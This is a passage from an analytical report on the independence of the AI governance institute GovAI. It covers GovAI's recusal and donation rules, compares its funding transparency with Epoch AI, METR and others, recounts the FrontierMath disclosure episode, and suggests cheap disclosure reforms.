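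Company ties do not explain the change of wording very well, because the timing is wrong. GovAI wrote about safe development when its formal ties were strongest, and adopted the friendlier wording after Allan Dafoe had left the board. Less formal ties could still have played a part, since companies were asking GovAI for more advice by 2025.

The main funder is even less likely to have caused the change, because the new wording gives more space to AI's benefits than to the risks the funder worries about.

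New evidence explains some of the shift. When Garfinkel wrote at the start of 2026, people with no technical training were building complex software with AI, so the harm from slow adoption was more obvious than in 2023. But GovAI's own study also suggested that dangerous capabilities were arriving early, so someone responding only to evidence might have written more about benefits without writing less about safety.

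American politics seems the best explanation. GovAI was opening an office in Washington and wanted to inform the US government's AI Action Plan. It switched from British to American spelling between the two reports. Its website now lists the Department of War and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, among the places where its alumni have worked. British politics may have had the same effect, since Ritchie and colleagues say the British government had called its approach to AI "pro-innovation" for years.

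Think tanks normally adapt their writing to their audience, which does little harm if only the introduction changes but matters more if the advice changes too. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licences might become justified if AI began to pose severe enough risks to public safety. GovAI's later research suggests that AI has come closer to posing such risks. Yet when GovAI summarised its 2025 work on regulation, it wrote about supervising developers and did not mention licences.

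Supervision can be strict, and GovAI's researchers may have decided that it would work better than licences. They may also have decided that nobody in Washington would listen to a proposal for licences. In that case, GovAI would have left out advice it expected officials to ignore, and the officials would have no way of knowing what was missing.

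## What protects GovAI's independence, and what do similar organisations do?

GovAI has published four rules to protect its independence, two on recusal and two on donations. They deal fairly well with someone who has an obvious stake in a particular decision, but they do not cover the choice of topics, private advice to companies or gifts from company employees. Similar organisations have gaps too, but some tell the public more than GovAI does.

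### The recusal rules

If a GovAI manager owned shares in Anthropic, GovAI's rule on moderate and strong conflicts of interest should stop them from deciding whether to publish a critique of the company.

The rule also covers affiliates, four of whom work at Google DeepMind. According to GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), GovAI sometimes asks affiliates to help assess candidates for its programmes, under non-disclosure agreements. An affiliate at Google DeepMind should presumably step aside if a candidate wants to spend a fellowship criticising the company's safety framework.

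However, GovAI does not define a moderate or strong conflict, or say who decides how strong someone's conflict is. A researcher who has applied to OpenAI might sincerely think the conflict is weak until they receive an offer. GovAI also doesn't specify who takes over if the director has the conflict, though presumably the board would.

GovAI's rules also do not mention outside coauthors. Two of the three people given the most credit for GovAI's main paper on regulation were OpenAI employees. It is unclear whether the rules would have kept them out of decisions about, for example, which developers should need a licence.

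People with a strong conflict are also not supposed to offer opinions or other "inputs that could plausibly bias decisions". But they may know more than anyone else at GovAI, especially if they have just left the company in question. GovAI could let them supply facts in writing, so that colleagues can check the facts and see where they came from.

### The donation rules

GovAI does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations, but their employees could still donate their own money. GovAI's published rules would also allow it to sell studies to companies, including frontier developers, though there is no sign that it has sold work to a frontier developer.

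GovAI may suggest unsuccessful applicants to other organisations with the applicants' consent, but it promises never to accept payment for sharing their information. Without that promise, AI companies could pay GovAI to refer candidates to them.

GovAI's promise to refuse compromising gifts applies to foundations as well as companies. GovAI researches donors, partly through public sources. This research might reveal that a new donor has a large stake in an AI company. But the promise is much harder to keep when the donor is Coefficient Giving.

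None of the four rules requires researchers to tell GovAI when they apply for a job at a company they write about.

### An out-of-date policy

On 31 May 2026, GovAI's conflict-of-interest page still listed Effective Ventures as its fiscal sponsor and Allan Dafoe as chair of its advisory board, although both arrangements had ended in 2024. Anyone consulting the page to complain about a conflict would have read, incorrectly, that the trustees of Effective Ventures had authority over GovAI.

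No newer conflict-of-interest policy appears to be public. In November 2026, the footer of GovAI's website linked to its privacy and cookie policies but not to a conflict-of-interest policy. GovAI had updated the privacy policy in July, and it correctly describes the organisation's current legal structure.

GovAI may well have a newer internal policy on conflicts of interest. It hired its first general counsel around the start of 2026, and the American tax return for charities includes a question about whether they have a written policy. But outsiders can't judge a policy they haven't seen, or tell whether staff still follow the old one.

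### The suggestions on the forum

After GovAI relaunched in 2021, the Effective Altruism Forum commenter who had objected to Dafoe's planned co-leadership suggested that GovAI permanently rule out taking money from companies and publish a commitment to keep naming its funders.

GovAI has not publicly adopted either suggestion. It still says only that it does not "currently" accept company donations, and it names its main funders each year, though it has not promised to.

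GovAI may have changed its wording in response to a smaller point. It originally said it took no money from "private companies", and the commenter asked whether that included companies listed on a stock exchange. The later wording, "for-profit organisations", clearly includes them.

The commenter also suggested that GovAI might accept money from outside the effective altruism movement only if every board member approved. They reasoned that it is often unclear whether a gift will compromise an institute's work, and that an institute that wants the money will be tempted to decide it won't. GovAI does not seem to have adopted this idea either.

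That was probably for the best, because Dafoe, a DeepMind employee, was on the advisory board at the time and could have vetoed new funders. The rule would also have exempted Open Philanthropy, the funder GovAI relied on most. A better rule would require the board to approve any gift worth more than 5% of GovAI's annual spending (about $600,000 in 2025), whoever gave it, with conflicted directors abstaining.

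### Four other organisations

The table compares GovAI with METR, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, all mentioned earlier, and with Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. "None apparent" means the organisation's public pages on funding or conflicts do not mention such a rule, though it may have one internally.

| | GovAI | Epoch AI | METR | AI Now | Ada Lovelace |
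|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor list | Main donors, without amounts | Gifts of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts | Many donors, without amounts | Foundations, without amounts | Incomplete, without amounts |
| Company money | No donations "currently" | Accepts payment for projects | None, but uses AI models for free | No donations "currently" | No company among its named funders |
| Rule on gifts from frontier developers' staff | None apparent | None apparent | Refuses them | None apparent | None apparent |
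| Rule on staff shareholdings | None apparent | None apparent | May be in its full conflict policy | None apparent | None apparent |
| Disclosure in papers | Varies | Promises to name industry sponsors | Promises to disclose unresolved conflicts in company assessments | No rule apparent | No rule apparent |

None of the five appears to publish a record of recusals, so GovAI is not unusual in that respect.

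Epoch AI is the most open about its donors. Its *Funders* list gives the month of each large gift and nearly always the amount. *Our Funding*, which seems to be an older version of the list, set the threshold for large gifts at $100,000.

The funding Epoch AI has published adds up to about $50.1 million, of which $47.8 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving. The total excludes small gifts and payments for projects, but Epoch AI seems to depend on Coefficient Giving even more than GovAI does. Publishing these amounts hasn't made Epoch AI less dependent on its main funder, but it lets anyone calculate that dependence in a few minutes. A similar estimate for GovAI has to rely on the funder's records, which have a gap.

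A list like this can also reveal smaller ties. Girish Sastry, who was first author on the paper on computing power while at OpenAI, gave Epoch AI $100,000 in December 2025. If he had given GovAI the same amount through a donation website, the public would probably not know.

Epoch AI is less open about payments from companies. It names projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic but doesn't say what they paid, so we can't tell what share of its income comes from them. It also invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor shares, arguing that any gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge, but it gives Epoch AI a financial interest in the industry it measures.

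METR has the strictest funding rules. It accepts no funding from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, no gifts made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" should also stop an employee from giving through a foundation or a friend. Previously, METR could accept gifts from employees other than senior decision-makers if those gifts made up less than half of its funding, according to its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*.

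METR still relies on companies for free access to their models. If a company stopped providing this for free after a harsh report, METR would have to pay for access or do less testing. METR discloses the free access on the same page as its donors.

The two institutes further from the AI companies are not more open about their finances than GovAI. The AI Now Institute names the foundations that fund it without giving amounts and qualifies its ban on company donations with the word "currently", as GovAI does. It also says that its grants are generally not for specific projects and that funders do not dictate its findings.

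The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 in collaboration with several organisations, including the technology industry body techUK, and is its main funder. The institute's *Our funders* names three other funders but omits the MacArthur Foundation, which awarded the Nuffield Foundation $500,000 in 2023 to support the institute for two years. GovAI's own list likewise omits something that a funder's records include.

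The institute is also a project of its main funder, the Nuffield Foundation, which reports on the institute's work in its *2025 Annual report and financial statements* (2026). GovAI is more legally independent of Coefficient Giving than the institute is of the Nuffield Foundation.

An organisation can also accept company money and be open about it. IPPR, a British think tank, takes funding from businesses and has the top transparency rating from a project called Who Funds You?, according to IPPR's *How we are funded*. GovAI's approach is closer to refusing company money while being less open about its funding.

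### What late disclosure cost Epoch AI

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult and previously unpublished maths problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI did not say that OpenAI had paid for the work.

On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support for FrontierMath the same day. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, said that the first four versions of Epoch AI's paper had not mentioned this support and complained that contributors had not known about the funding.

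The contract partly explains the delay. Epoch AI said in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role publicly. It had asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. However, many of the mathematicians writing the problems didn't know that an AI company was paying, though the contract had always allowed Epoch AI to tell them.

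OpenAI also owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see nearly all the solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted mistakes and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. He also said that Epoch AI had kept some problems back for independent tests. But Epoch AI said in its own account that it was still finalising this set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions.

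OpenAI staff said they had not used FrontierMath to develop o3, and that may be true. But the late disclosure made an impressive result look suspicious, and Epoch AI lost some goodwill among the people whose help it needed. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a record of discussions among users of the proof-checking language, one participant suggested creating benchmarks without non-disclosure agreements.

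Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It has continued to work with OpenAI, including on a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, so stricter disclosure evidently did not end the relationship.

Even without taking company money, GovAI could face a similar problem if it praised a safety framework and readers later learned it had advised on the draft.

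### Cheap improvements

The most useful change would be to add a disclosure of two or three sentences to every GovAI publication that assesses a company. It would state whether GovAI had advised the company on the subject, and whether any author owned shares in the company or had recently worked there. Readers would then have this information as they read the assessment.

The main objection is that companies may share drafts only in confidence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover METR's relationships with AI companies and its funding as well as technical secrets. But GovAI could agree with a company to keep its advice secret but disclose that it gave some. GovAI should settle this before starting work, as the FrontierMath case shows. If a company refused, GovAI could still advise it, but should leave public assessments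 of that company to others.

Employees might reasonably object to publishing their investments, so GovAI could leave out the amounts and any index funds, which many people own without choosing the companies in them. Coefficient Giving's policy on personal investments bans staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, but exempts index funds. GovAI could also adopt this ban.

Publishing the size of large donations would take almost as little work, because GovAI already has the figures and its main funder publishes most of them. Some donors might stop giving if they were named, but GovAI could publish a single total for those who want to stay anonymous.

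GovAI also needs a rule on gifts from people at frontier developers, preferably before Anthropic's staff can give away more of their shares in 2027. METR's complete ban is the easiest rule to explain. But some employees of these developers want stricter regulation of their own industry, and their money could reduce GovAI's reliance on one funder. Encode, an advocacy group, refuses money from companies and from executives at frontier developers but accepts it from ordinary employees, according to its *Donate* page.

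GovAI could follow Encode and add a limit on the total. METR's old limit, half of annual spending, would be too high, since it would have allowed GovAI nearly $6 million in 2025. A 10% limit would have allowed about $1.2 million, which GovAI could lose without having to close a programme.

A new conflict-of-interest page would need a few examples of moderate and strong conflicts and the name of whoever decides doubtful cases. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has funded GovAI, posted a draft of its own policy for comment on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Request for Feedback*. Detailed rules can encourage people to look for loopholes, so GovAI should present the examples as a guide rather than a complete list.

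GovAI could also publish how many conflicts its staff declared each year and how many recusals followed. The University of Cambridge's *University-wide Conflict of Interest Policy* requires senior decision-makers to declare their interests every year, and other staff to do so when a conflict arises. At an institute of about 60 people, colleagues might guess who made a particular declaration, so GovAI should publish only totals. A low number of recusals would be hard to interpret by itself, but 12 recusals from 30 declared conflicts would suggest that staff were using the system, while no declarations would suggest that they weren't.

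To find topics its staff never propose, GovAI could ask a few critics each year what it should study, then publish their suggestions with a sentence on why it accepted or rejected each one. GovAI could choose friendly critics or give polite excuses, and good researchers shouldn't have to work on whatever outsiders demand. But if for five years it rejected every proposal that threatened frontier developers' profits, readers could see the pattern.
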